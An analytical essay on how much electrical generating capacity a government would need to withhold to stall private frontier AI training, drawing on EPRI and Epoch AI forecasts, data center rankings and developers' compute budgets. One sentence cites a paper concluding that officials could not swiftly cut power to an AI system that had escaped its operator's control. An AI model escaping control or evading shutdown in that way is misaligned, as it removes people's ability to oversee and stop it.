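# How much generating capacity a state would need to withhold to stall private frontier AI training

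## The question and the electrical terms it needs

AI companies train their most capable models in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. A government could try to hold these companies back by limiting their power supply. How many gigawatts would it have to withhold, and for how long, to stall private work at the frontier of AI? A government might do this to keep an AI project that it runs or backs ahead of private ones, or it might have no project and simply want to slow private development.

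Much of the American debate about a state-led project began with the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published in November 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would have made private developers the program's contractors and left few rivals to deny power to. It did not propose withholding power from anyone. It also asked for a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defense orders, under which suppliers must fill rated orders before all others. If the rating covered transformers or gas turbines, a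 developer outside the program would wait longer for the equipment to power a new site, though this is a much milder measure than deliberately denying it electricity.

There is no public record of a government denying private developers electricity to hold back their AI work. The record is much fuller for the United States than for other countries, so a refusal elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. Several American proposals would use the same powers to help developers instead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the federal government to help very large AI sites with energy and permits in return for stronger security at the laboratories. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from a leading developer, calls for faster permits and, where national security requires it, compulsory connections to the grid.

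American states began to restrict data centers in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than stalling AI training. New York paused environmental permits for the largest sites for one year, and CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the governor cited utility bills and natural resources. New Mexico's incoming governor has promised a pause, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that constituents there are worried about electricity prices and water.

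A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes closer to deliberately slowing AI. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, it would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. TechRadar's *Congress is way behind where it should be* describes the purpose as slowing development so that government oversight can catch up. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026) listed the Senate and House versions as still before Congress in November. The bill would not cut the electricity supply to data centers already running. It would apply to "all new AI data center projects", which is broad enough to include a government's own.

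### Training runs and data centers

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. A model is a very large set of numbers, which encode nothing useful at the start. Chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output misses the target, and adjust the numbers slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in arithmetic operations. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, at around 500 trillion trillion operations. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform that many.

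Developers cut the time to months by using many chips at once. An AI data center is essentially a group of buildings that holds, powers and cools those chips. The chips must exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together in cabinets called racks. One common type of rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 Nvidia processors. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips.

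The same buildings can also do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but models have millions of users, and Anthropic cites a common expectation that inference will eventually need at least as much power as training. Training the largest models has needed a great deal of power delivered to a few places, while developers can spread inference over many smaller sites. A government that controls the supply can meter how much electricity a site draws, but this reveals very little about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for certain who is using the computing power in a finished data center.

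### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and the capacity of a grid

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy a site drawing 1 GW uses in one hour. A thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

A data center site that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8,760 GWh, or nearly 9 TWh, in a year of 8,760 hours. By Epoch AI's figures, that is about what the city of Seattle uses. It is also about 0.2 percent of the average output of all power plants in the United States and about 3 percent of the average output in the United Kingdom, where a site that size is a matter for national planning.

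Dividing annual energy use by the hours in a year gives average power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that all American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national demand. That is an average of about 20 GW. The average doesn't show whether there will be enough power at the worst hour, on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning, which is what a grid operator most needs to know. Data centers run day and night, so they add to demand at that hour too.

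The distinction matters for training too. A run that takes 100 days at 1 GW uses 2,400 GWh. If a government allowed the developer only half the power, and the developer ran half as many of the same chips, the run would use the same energy but take about 200 days. Cutting a run's power therefore makes it take longer, and prevents it only if the developer cannot wait that long.

Forecasts often mix two common measures of a site's power. IT power is the electrical capacity the computing hardware needs. Facility power, which the grid has to deliver, is IT power plus cooling and other overhead. If overhead takes a fifth of the total at the 1 GW site, 0.8 GW of IT power remains, enough for at most 8,000 of the racks described above, with about 576,000 processors. On the same assumption, a forecast of 1 GW of IT power means 1.25 GW at the site's grid connection. Readers have to convert forecasts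 to the same measure before comparing them, including those Anthropic lists in arguing that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028, where one covers IT power alone and another covers the operation of data centers of every kind.

Power plants have a similar pair of capacity figures. Nameplate capacity is the maximum output a plant is rated to produce. Accredited capacity is the part of that output grid planners count on during the hours of greatest need. A gas plant can break down or run short of fuel, so planners count on somewhat less than its rating. A solar farm produces nothing after dark, so planners count on almost none of its capacity where demand peaks on winter evenings. Planners also require a reserve margin, which is accredited capacity above expected peak demand, expressed as a percentage of that demand.

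With an illustrative reserve margin of 15 percent, the 1 GW site requires 1.15 GW of accredited capacity. If planners accredit gas plants at 80 percent of their rating, that takes about 1.4 GW of nameplate gas capacity. If they accredit solar farms at 10 percent, which is plausible on a grid with evening peaks, it takes 11.5 GW of nameplate solar capacity. To deny the site its 1 GW by keeping plants off the grid, a government would therefore have to withhold much more nameplate capacity if the plants were solar than if they were gas.

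Epoch AI gives the United States "around 500 GW in total power capacity", but this is average output. The estimate that CSIS cites implies a similar figure. If 176 TWh is 4.4 percent of demand, total demand is about 4,000 TWh a year, or about 460 GW on average. Nameplate capacity is far higher because most plants stand idle or run below their rating for much of the year.

### The argument in four premises

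The case that a government could stall private AI by withholding power, whether it shuts off supply, refuses new connections or uses up the spare capacity itself, depends on four claims:

1. Progress at the frontier needs a growing amount of computation.
2. That computation needs a growing amount of electrical power.
3. The state controls enough of the power.
4. Developers cannot make up the loss through greater efficiency or other supplies.

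All four have to hold. If they do, the government need not switch anything off to stall a developer. A developer that must keep growing to make progress will stall if its power supply stops growing.

Anthropic reports, from public data and its own research, that models' capabilities keep growing predictably with the computation and energy used in training. It had an interest in this claim, which it made in a paper asking for help with power. Epoch AI, a more neutral party, finds that the computation behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year. This finding describes what developers have chosen to do, and doesn't show whether they could have made the same progress with less computation. That depends largely on how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

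Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview of the group's work on the subject, reports that the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by roughly 40 percent a year. Since training computation grows fivefold a year, this doubling implies about two and a half times as much computation per gigawatt each year. More efficient chips explain a good part of that increase. Longer training runs can explain some of the rest, because they spread the work over more days at lower power.

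State control is harder to judge, partly because "the state" is several bodies. In the United States, a large AI site may need permits from federal, state and local authorities, approval from a state utility commission for new transmission lines, and a utility's consent to connect to the grid. Anthropic lists these steps as obstacles to construction. A government could use them to delay a site, but a president directs only some of them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. On-site backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A slow campaign of refusing connections would meet different obstacles from an emergency shutdown of a running system. In Texas, the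 grid operator has paused approvals for large new data center connections since August 2026, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), an analysis by the energy research firm Rystad Energy.

Developers could respond by installing more efficient chips, using better training methods, building their own power plants or moving the work abroad. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Rystad Energy counts about half of the data center capacity planned in Texas as generating at least some of its own power, but does not think this would let developers escape the state's restrictions. A private plant still needs permits, equipment and fuel, all of which a determined government can also restrict.

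### The calculation

The estimate starts from the baseline need: the facility power that developers would use at a given date if nobody interfered. Subtracting the power that the government still allows them gives the amount withheld. Some of this they will find elsewhere, and the fraction they recover is the replacement share. What remains is the net shortfall:

Net shortfall = (baseline need − power allowed) × (1 − replacement share)

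Suppose the developer with the 1 GW site needs to double its power every year, so that after two years it needs 4 GW. If the government has held it to 1 GW, it has withheld 3 GW. If the developer replaces a third of that with its own gas plants, it has 2 GW in all, half of what it needed. If the government withheld the full 4 GW, the developer would still have about 1.3 GW at the same replacement share, more than it started with. Replacement therefore raises the number of gigawatts that a government must withhold, and it also sets a minimum below which withholding can't reduce the developer's power unless the government closes off the other sources too. The share may well change as the limit tightens, since developers will use the easiest substitutes first.

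As chips become more efficient, a developer needs less power for the same amount of computation. If the developer replaced its chips every year and each generation did 40 percent more computation per unit of energy, a site held at 1 GW would do about twice as much computation after two years. A developer growing at Epoch AI's fivefold annual rate would by then do 25 times as much as when it started. Whether the capped site's slower growth counts as stalling depends on the government's aim. Keeping private developers behind may be enough for a state that wants its own project to lead, but a state that wants a halt has to stop even the slow gains.

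The date when withholding begins matters as much as the amount withheld. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI site takes around two years to build, so if a government refused a project in 2027, before construction began, the developer would not be short of that power until about 2029. Until then, it would keep opening sites already under way. Rystad Energy finds that only 16 percent of the planned American capacity it expects to be built still needs approval.

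## How much power a frontier training run needs, now and by 2030

Developers rarely publish how much power a frontier training run uses, but outsiders can estimate it when they know what hardware the developer used, as they do for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), xAI trained the model with roughly 400 trillion trillion operations, probably over about 120 days.

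To finish in that time, the chips had to perform about 39 million trillion operations every second. An Nvidia H100, the processor xAI used, can in theory perform about 1,000 trillion a second, but large training runs usually achieve only 30 to 40 percent of that. At 40 percent, the run would take about 96,000 processors. Each is rated at 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling brings the total to about 1,500 watts. The run therefore needed about 145 megawatts (MW), or 0.145 GW. This is close to the peak capacity of around 150 MW that EPRI gives for the cluster, which had at least 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023, needed only 22 MW.

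### The formula behind the forecast

The same steps give a formula for any run:

Power = training computation ÷ (run duration × hardware efficiency)

Annual growth rates combine in the same way, so a forecaster who knows how fast the three quantities on the right are growing can work out how fast power will grow. In EPRI's example, computation grows fourfold a year, run duration by 26 percent and hardware efficiency by 40 percent:

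4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27

The power needed for the largest runs would then grow by a factor of 2.27 a year. EPRI also measured past growth directly from the hardware used to train earlier models and found a factor of 2.1 or 2.2, depending on which models and years it counted. The results differ slightly because the datasets are not identical.

EPRI assumed that through 2030 computation would keep growing at its past rate, efficiency would improve somewhat faster than before, and training runs would lengthen more slowly.

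| Quantity | Past growth per year | Growth per year assumed or forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26 to 40 percent | 33 to 52 percent |
| Run duration | 26 to 50 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
| Power of the largest runs | 2.2 times | 2.6 times (2.2 to 2.9) |

The rate for computation has held since 2018, through several changes in how developers build models. The lower value for efficiency is the average of two estimates for AI chips. The higher value adds a doubling over five years from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers are less precise but let a chip do more operations for the same energy. EPRI expects slower growth in duration because many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks falling behind its rivals.

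EPRI then repeatedly drew random values for the three inputs from these ranges and calculated the annual growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6 times a year, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. From these results, EPRI forecast that the largest run will need 1 to 2 GW of facility power by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The estimate for 2030 depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate. EPRI gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but its trend line is at about 80 MW, and the published range follows from the lower figure. At 2.2 times a year, 80 MW grows to about 4 GW by the start of 2030, and at 2.9 times a year it grows to about 16 GW. The middle rate gives 9.5 GW. If EPRI had started from Grok 3's 150 MW, the range would have been about 8 to 31 GW. EPRI fitted a line to the five largest models at any given time, then raised it somewhat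 to represent the leading run, because a trend based only on the few record-setting runs would have been less reliable.

### How much depends on the inputs

Small changes in the assumptions compound into large differences by 2030. If run duration keeps growing at 26 percent a year, while computation and efficiency grow at the middle of EPRI's assumed rates, the power required multiplies by about 2.35 each year. The leading run then needs 5.7 GW at the start of 2030 instead of 9.5 GW. If computation grew only threefold a year and the other inputs stayed at their middle values, the leading run would need about 1.7 GW, well below the published range.

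EPRI warns that the inputs depend on one another, although the formula treats them as independent. Training computation depends partly on duration, because a cluster that runs for longer does more operations. If runs stop getting longer, developers may build bigger clusters to keep computation growing at the old rate, as the forecast assumes, or they may accept slower growth. Epoch AI calls this an important uncertainty in its own summary of the work, and for that reason shows a plain continuation of the past trend, at 2.2 times a year, beside the main forecast. This gives the low end of the range, about 4 GW in 2030.

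Efficiency raises a similar problem, because if a state withheld power, developers might use better chips to do more computation with the power they had. The forecast is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much power developers would use without interference, which is how the baseline need is defined, but it can't show how much computation they would lose under a limit.

EPRI did not model whether utilities could deliver the power either, and it doubts the higher growth rates are achievable. Cost is another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers, gives a typical capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, a 4 GW cluster would cost about $120 billion and a 16 GW cluster about $480 billion. For comparison, EPRI cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would together invest up to $371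 billion in AI data centers in 2025. Their spending has since risen, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research, reports that capital spending at five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference, but they probably can't double their borrowing every year until 2030.

### Two other projections from 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of AI chips on a single campus) and fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The power these systems needed had doubled about every 13 months since 2019. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 MW. If growth continued at the same pace, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW, two million chips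 and $200 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint, ahead of chips and money.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects much slower growth than EPRI but reaches a similar number because it starts from a larger machine. Colossus had doubled in size since the training of Grok 3, so its 300 MW was about twice what that run had needed. If EPRI's middle rate and the trend in supercomputers both continue, then from about the end of 2028 the leading run will need more power than the leading supercomputer uses. Developers would then have to spread the run over several campuses or build large sites faster than they did between 2019 and 2025. The rough agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rely on data from Epoch AI, which prepared the EPRI paper, and three of the four people who wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* were affiliated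 with Epoch AI.

Anthropic expected much faster growth. In July 2025 it anticipated using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028, if the United States removed the obstacles to building them. Since a handful of American companies would need similar sites, it estimated that all frontier training in the country would require 20 to 25 GW by 2028. Its 5 GW figure for a single run in 2028 is 2.5 to 5 times EPRI's. Anthropic knows its own plans better than outsiders do, but it used these numbers to support a request for government help, and its expectations had already slipped. EPRI notes that Anthropic had earlier predicted needing 5 GW, spread over connected sites, by 2027.

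### What developers have built

By late 2026 there was enough construction to test the early part of these forecasts. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, the largest is the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Next are Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The ranking uses IT power, so the last column of the table converts its figures to facility power for comparison with EPRI's. The conversion uses Epoch AI's usual ratios, which are 1.2 for the large cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

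| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Projected IT power | Facility power at the later date, or now if no projection is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | about 2.3 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | about 2.1 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – | about 1.2 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW (2028) | about 2.7 GW |

These figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI buys satellite images, counts the cooling units on and around the buildings, and calculates how much heat the units can remove. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this cooling capacity indicates roughly how much power the hardware can use. When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it uses those instead because they give a more reliable estimate. Permits and company statements provide further checks. Epoch AI thinks its estimates fall within a factor of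 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle probably has between 740 and 1,450 MW and may not be ahead of Colossus 2.

Misidentifying a site's cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Its projection of 2,263 MW for the same site could also prove wrong if Microsoft changes its plans. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025, and EPRI listed the site that August as a 1.5 GW project for 2027, possibly delayed or canceled. The planned capacity has since grown, and the schedule has slipped past 2027.

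Developers have roughly kept to their announced plans. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene would each pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. With the usual ratios, all three had passed it by November. At least two seem to have been late, though a delay of a few months matters little to a forecast for 2030. Colossus 2 was due in February and Abilene in July, but Epoch AI's figures from June 2026 show that Colossus 2 had only half the computing capacity in April that Epoch AI expected it to have in July, and that Abilene had half the capacity in May that was expected in November.

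The largest sites are also somewhat ahead of the trend that Pilz and colleagues found, which implies a leading system of about 0.87 GW in November 2026. New Carlisle has 1.04 GW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI found a faster trend in September 2026, with the record for IT power at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range for training runs.

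A companion analysis by Epoch AI from June 2026 lends some support to the formula. It found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown by 3.3 times a year since August 2024. Dividing that by the growth in power gives an increase of a little over 40 percent a year in computation per unit of power, which is within the range EPRI assumed for hardware efficiency. This is a loose check because the computing trend is based on ten data points, and varying them within their margins of error produced growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

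Known plans for 2028 fall short of the ten-month doubling trend. If New Carlisle's record kept doubling at that pace, the largest site in the second quarter of 2028 would have about 3.6 GW of IT power. The largest that Epoch AI can identify, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW. The gap may close, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and a developer could break ground on a large site in 2027 and still use it in 2028. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6 years.

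The same plans provide more than enough power for the 1 to 2 GW per run that EPRI forecasts for 2028. Anthropic's 5 GW site for that year looks out of reach, because New Carlisle, the largest of the planned sites listed under Anthropic's name, would have less than half that power. Anthropic's 2 GW for 2027 is more plausible, since Colossus 2, which Anthropic uses along with others, should have about that much facility power by then. For 2030, a single site would need about 1.5 times Fairwater's planned facility power to reach the bottom of EPRI's range and almost 6 times to reach the top.

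Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the EPRI forecast in 2026. Its updates that year measured the growth of sites, which are much easier to observe than training runs.

### Why a site's capacity is an upper limit

A training run at a 1.2 GW site can draw at most 1.2 GW, and most runs there will draw less. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70 percent of their rated power on average, although the supply has to cover the peaks. More importantly, a run may use only some of the site's chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the Fairwater sites. The contracts that divide such sites among their users are often secret.

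Even a site with a single user may not work as one machine. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts a group of buildings as one data center even if they are not networked together or the developer uses some of them for work other than training. Companies also build more capacity than one run needs to keep their options open. According to EPRI, the campus of about 2 GW that Amazon and Anthropic planned could support a single enormous run, but Amazon may use it for other work if runs that large prove unnecessary.

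The limit applies to each site, so a developer can exceed it by splitting a run across several. Google DeepMind has trained Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could work across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The sites would have to exchange model updates throughout the run, over long fiber-optic connections that make training less efficient. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they connect distant ones. If a state limited the size of individual sites, developers would have a reason to connect them sooner.

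A site's power is also an imperfect guide to its computing capacity, because some sites have more efficient chips than others. New Carlisle has the most IT power of any site that Epoch AI tracks, but Epoch AI names Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

### GPT-5 and the missing figures for 2026

All these forecasts assume that the leading runs keep getting larger, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was an exception. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, lists about 60 trillion trillion operations for GPT-5 and about 400 trillion trillion for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the long-term trend, GPT-5 would have used about twice as much computation as GPT-4.5, but it used roughly a sixth as much. If both runs had used the same type of chip and lasted equally long, GPT-5 would have needed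 about a sixth of the power.

The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has disclosed little about either run. EPRI's rougher estimate of 200 trillion trillion operations for GPT-4.5 would make GPT-5's run closer to a third of that size. On either estimate, OpenAI produced its next flagship model with a much smaller run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, plausibly explain this. They improve with extra training after the initial phase and with more computation during use, so a developer can make a better model without a larger initial run. EPRI expects this extra training to grow as well, in which case the drop in training computation would be temporary.

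One model is not enough to show that a trend that has held since 2018 has ended, and the largest run on the list, for Grok 4 in 2025, was bigger than the one for GPT-4.5. But the EPRI forecast is for the run that uses the most computation, which may not produce the best model. If a competitive model needs only a fraction of the largest run's power, a state that relied on the forecast would withhold too little. It might deny a developer the 2 GW forecast for 2028 but leave the developer several hundred megawatts, which could still be enough to train a competitive model.

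Figures for the 2026 frontier runs would help settle this, but there appears to be no public estimate of the power or computation any of them used. None of that year's flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is among the largest runs listed in *Power & grid demand*. EPRI's growth rates imply that the leading run in November 2026 would need between 340 and 570 MW. The biggest sites could supply about twice that or more, so a run of that size is physically possible, but no public evidence shows whether a developer has done one.

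At the same growth rates, the leading run would first need more than 1 GW between mid-2027 and early 2028. Until then, a state that capped every private site at 1 GW would leave developers enough power at a single site for the largest run EPRI expects.

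## One training run or the developer's whole supply of computing power

A cap on individual sites restricts only a developer's largest training runs, which use a small part of its chips. A state could deny power to the site of one run, or more widely to all of a developer's research compute (the chips it uses for experiments and training) or its whole fleet (every AI chip it owns or rents, including those that serve customers). The damage from losing one site depends on how much of the fleet the run was using and how easily the developer can move other chips to the same work.

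### How developers divide their compute

The best-known estimate covers OpenAI in 2024, when the company owned few AI chips and rented nearly all the ones it used. Epoch AI took reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and separately estimated the cost of training the models it released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the result. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs that produced the released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released. EPRI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend another $2 billion on inference that year. On these figures, all the final runs together took about 7 percent of OpenAI's $7 billion in compute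 spending.

Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual, using the share-sale documents of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each released model, they estimated the hours of chip time by dividing the number of operations by the chips' probable speed, then multiplied those hours by a likely rental price. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if the training of its video models is excluded.

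These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Spending is probably the better guide for a state that withholds power, because a site needs enough capacity for all its chips, including idle ones.

The 2024 figures are out of date. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of that year to 1.9 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and inference each used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, though leaked accounts suggest that research may have used slightly more. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft, presumably for computing, while OpenAI's entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion.

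OpenAI's research compute grew even though GPT-5's final training run was much smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A state that estimated OpenAI's power needs from its latest final run would have concluded that they had fallen sharply, although OpenAI's computing fleet tripled that year.

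The best figures for 2026 come from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. Free public access probably accounts for most of the rest. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff running its Claude models, so pure research compute may be well below two-thirds. Anthropic does not separate final training runs from experiments, and no other frontier developer appears to have published that split for 2026.

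How a company divides its computing power varies widely with its business. EPRI cites a 2022 paper in which Facebook used 70 percent of its AI power for inference, 20 percent for training and 10 percent for experiments. OpenAI expects research to need much more. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* reports that the company projects spending roughly $122 billion on computing for research alone by 2028.

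### Moving chips from customers to training

Suppose a state had cut power to the site of OpenAI's largest training run at the end of 2025. EPRI's growth rates imply that a leading run then needed about 0.2 GW. OpenAI would have had 1.7 GW left, with a little over half of it serving customers. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so OpenAI could have resumed the run on about a fifth of the chips serving customers, without taking any from its other research. Users would have noticed slower answers or tighter limits. To leave OpenAI with too little power for the run, the state would have had to withhold more than 1.7 GW, or about nine-tenths of the company's total.

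No developer would give all its chips to one run, because it would then have no income and no experiments from which to plan the next model. But the example shows how much computing power a developer could move from other work to protect a run. The leading run's share of its developer's supply has probably not changed much since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At EPRI's growth rates, the leading run would use 0.4 to 0.7 GW by then, still around a tenth of either company's capacity.

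Moving a run requires replacement chips at one large site or at several with fast connections between them, and a developer that serves its customers from many small sites may not have enough chips in the right place. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one kind needs work before it runs well on another. Taking chips from customers also costs revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, almost $7 for each dollar, and would probably cut experiments before it gave up much of that income.

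A developer can also rent chips from a rival. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, disclosed in its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. If a state had cut power to Colossus 2 to stop Grok 5, Anthropic would have lost computing power too. SpaceX could have reclaimed some of the older site, though the contract requires 90 days' notice. According to Tom's Hardware, neither side can end the arrangement until its initial periods expire in early 2027.

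Research compute is the hardest of these targets to isolate. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a state that wanted to restrict only research could not rely on a power meter and would need on-site inspectors or truthful reports from the developer. A state that only withholds electricity can limit a site or a fleet, but the developer decides which workloads to cut.

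If a state restricted research compute, it would probably hurt the leading developers most. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by learning what worked for others. MiniMax spent a high share of its compute on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, so the evidence is thin. A leader has nobody to copy, so cutting its experiments would slow its next model even if the state left the final run alone.

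### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after the initial phase of training, makes training harder to separate from inference. The model attempts the same problem many times, for example by writing a piece of code, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the training data therefore comes from inference, because the developer produces the attempts by running the model much as it would for a customer.

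Chips reach a smaller fraction of their theoretical speed in inference than in ordinary training, so Denain and Wu assume lower speeds for reinforcement learning, which involves inference. At lower speeds, the same number of operations takes more chips or more time. A power forecast that assumes the usual 30 to 40 percent of theoretical speed throughout will therefore be too low for a run with much reinforcement learning.

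Reinforcement learning also gives developers more choice about where to train, because the inference it involves does not need one large site. In principle, a developer could generate attempts at the sites that normally serve its customers and send the results to a central site, which would update the model and send back copies. If a state limited training sites but spared those used for inference so that the public could keep using AI, part of the training could continue at the inference sites.

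### Trading power for time

A developer that loses power can also let a run take longer. A run that needs 4 GW, the low end of EPRI's forecast for 2030, for 100 days would take 400 days with 1 GW and the same type of chip. A state that withheld three-quarters of the power would therefore delay the model by 300 days.

Past runs have mostly been much shorter. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days and Meta's Llama 405B took 90. The longest run EPRI found for a recent large model was Falcon-180B's, which took 180 days.

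In a 2022 analysis that EPRI cites, Sevilla and colleagues argued that developers should not stretch a run beyond 14 to 15 months. Chips and training methods keep improving, but a developer largely commits to both when a run begins. If the run lasts longer than that, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and have a better model by the same day.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that for every year a developer waits, better chips and methods together let it do 2.3 times as much useful work with the same power. Compare two runs at 1 GW that end on the same date, one lasting two years and the other lasting one year. The longer run has twice the time, but the shorter one starts a year later and works 2.3 times as effectively, so it comes out ahead. If improvement is steady, the best length for a run with a fixed end date is:

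Best duration in years = 1 ÷ ln(annual improvement factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 2.3 gives 1.2 years, or a little over 14 months, which is consistent with the published limit.

The 400-day run lasts just over 13 months, so it is still worth doing. At 0.8 GW it would take 500 days, more than 16 months, and the developer would do better to wait for improved chips or train with less computation. The lowest useful supply for a run that normally needs 4 GW for 100 days is therefore about 0.9 GW. If runs are already longer, a developer can do without a smaller share of its power. EPRI's middle assumption is that runs will last about 200 days by 2030. A developer could stretch a 200-day run to 15 months and do without a little over half of its power, compared with almost four-fifths for a 100-day run.

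This assumes that rivals are free to start later, but a state might leave every private developer short of power. The fear of falling behind, which now keeps runs short, would then weaken. Each developer could more easily make up for having less power by training for longer, and runs would probably lengthen from 100 days toward the 14-month limit.

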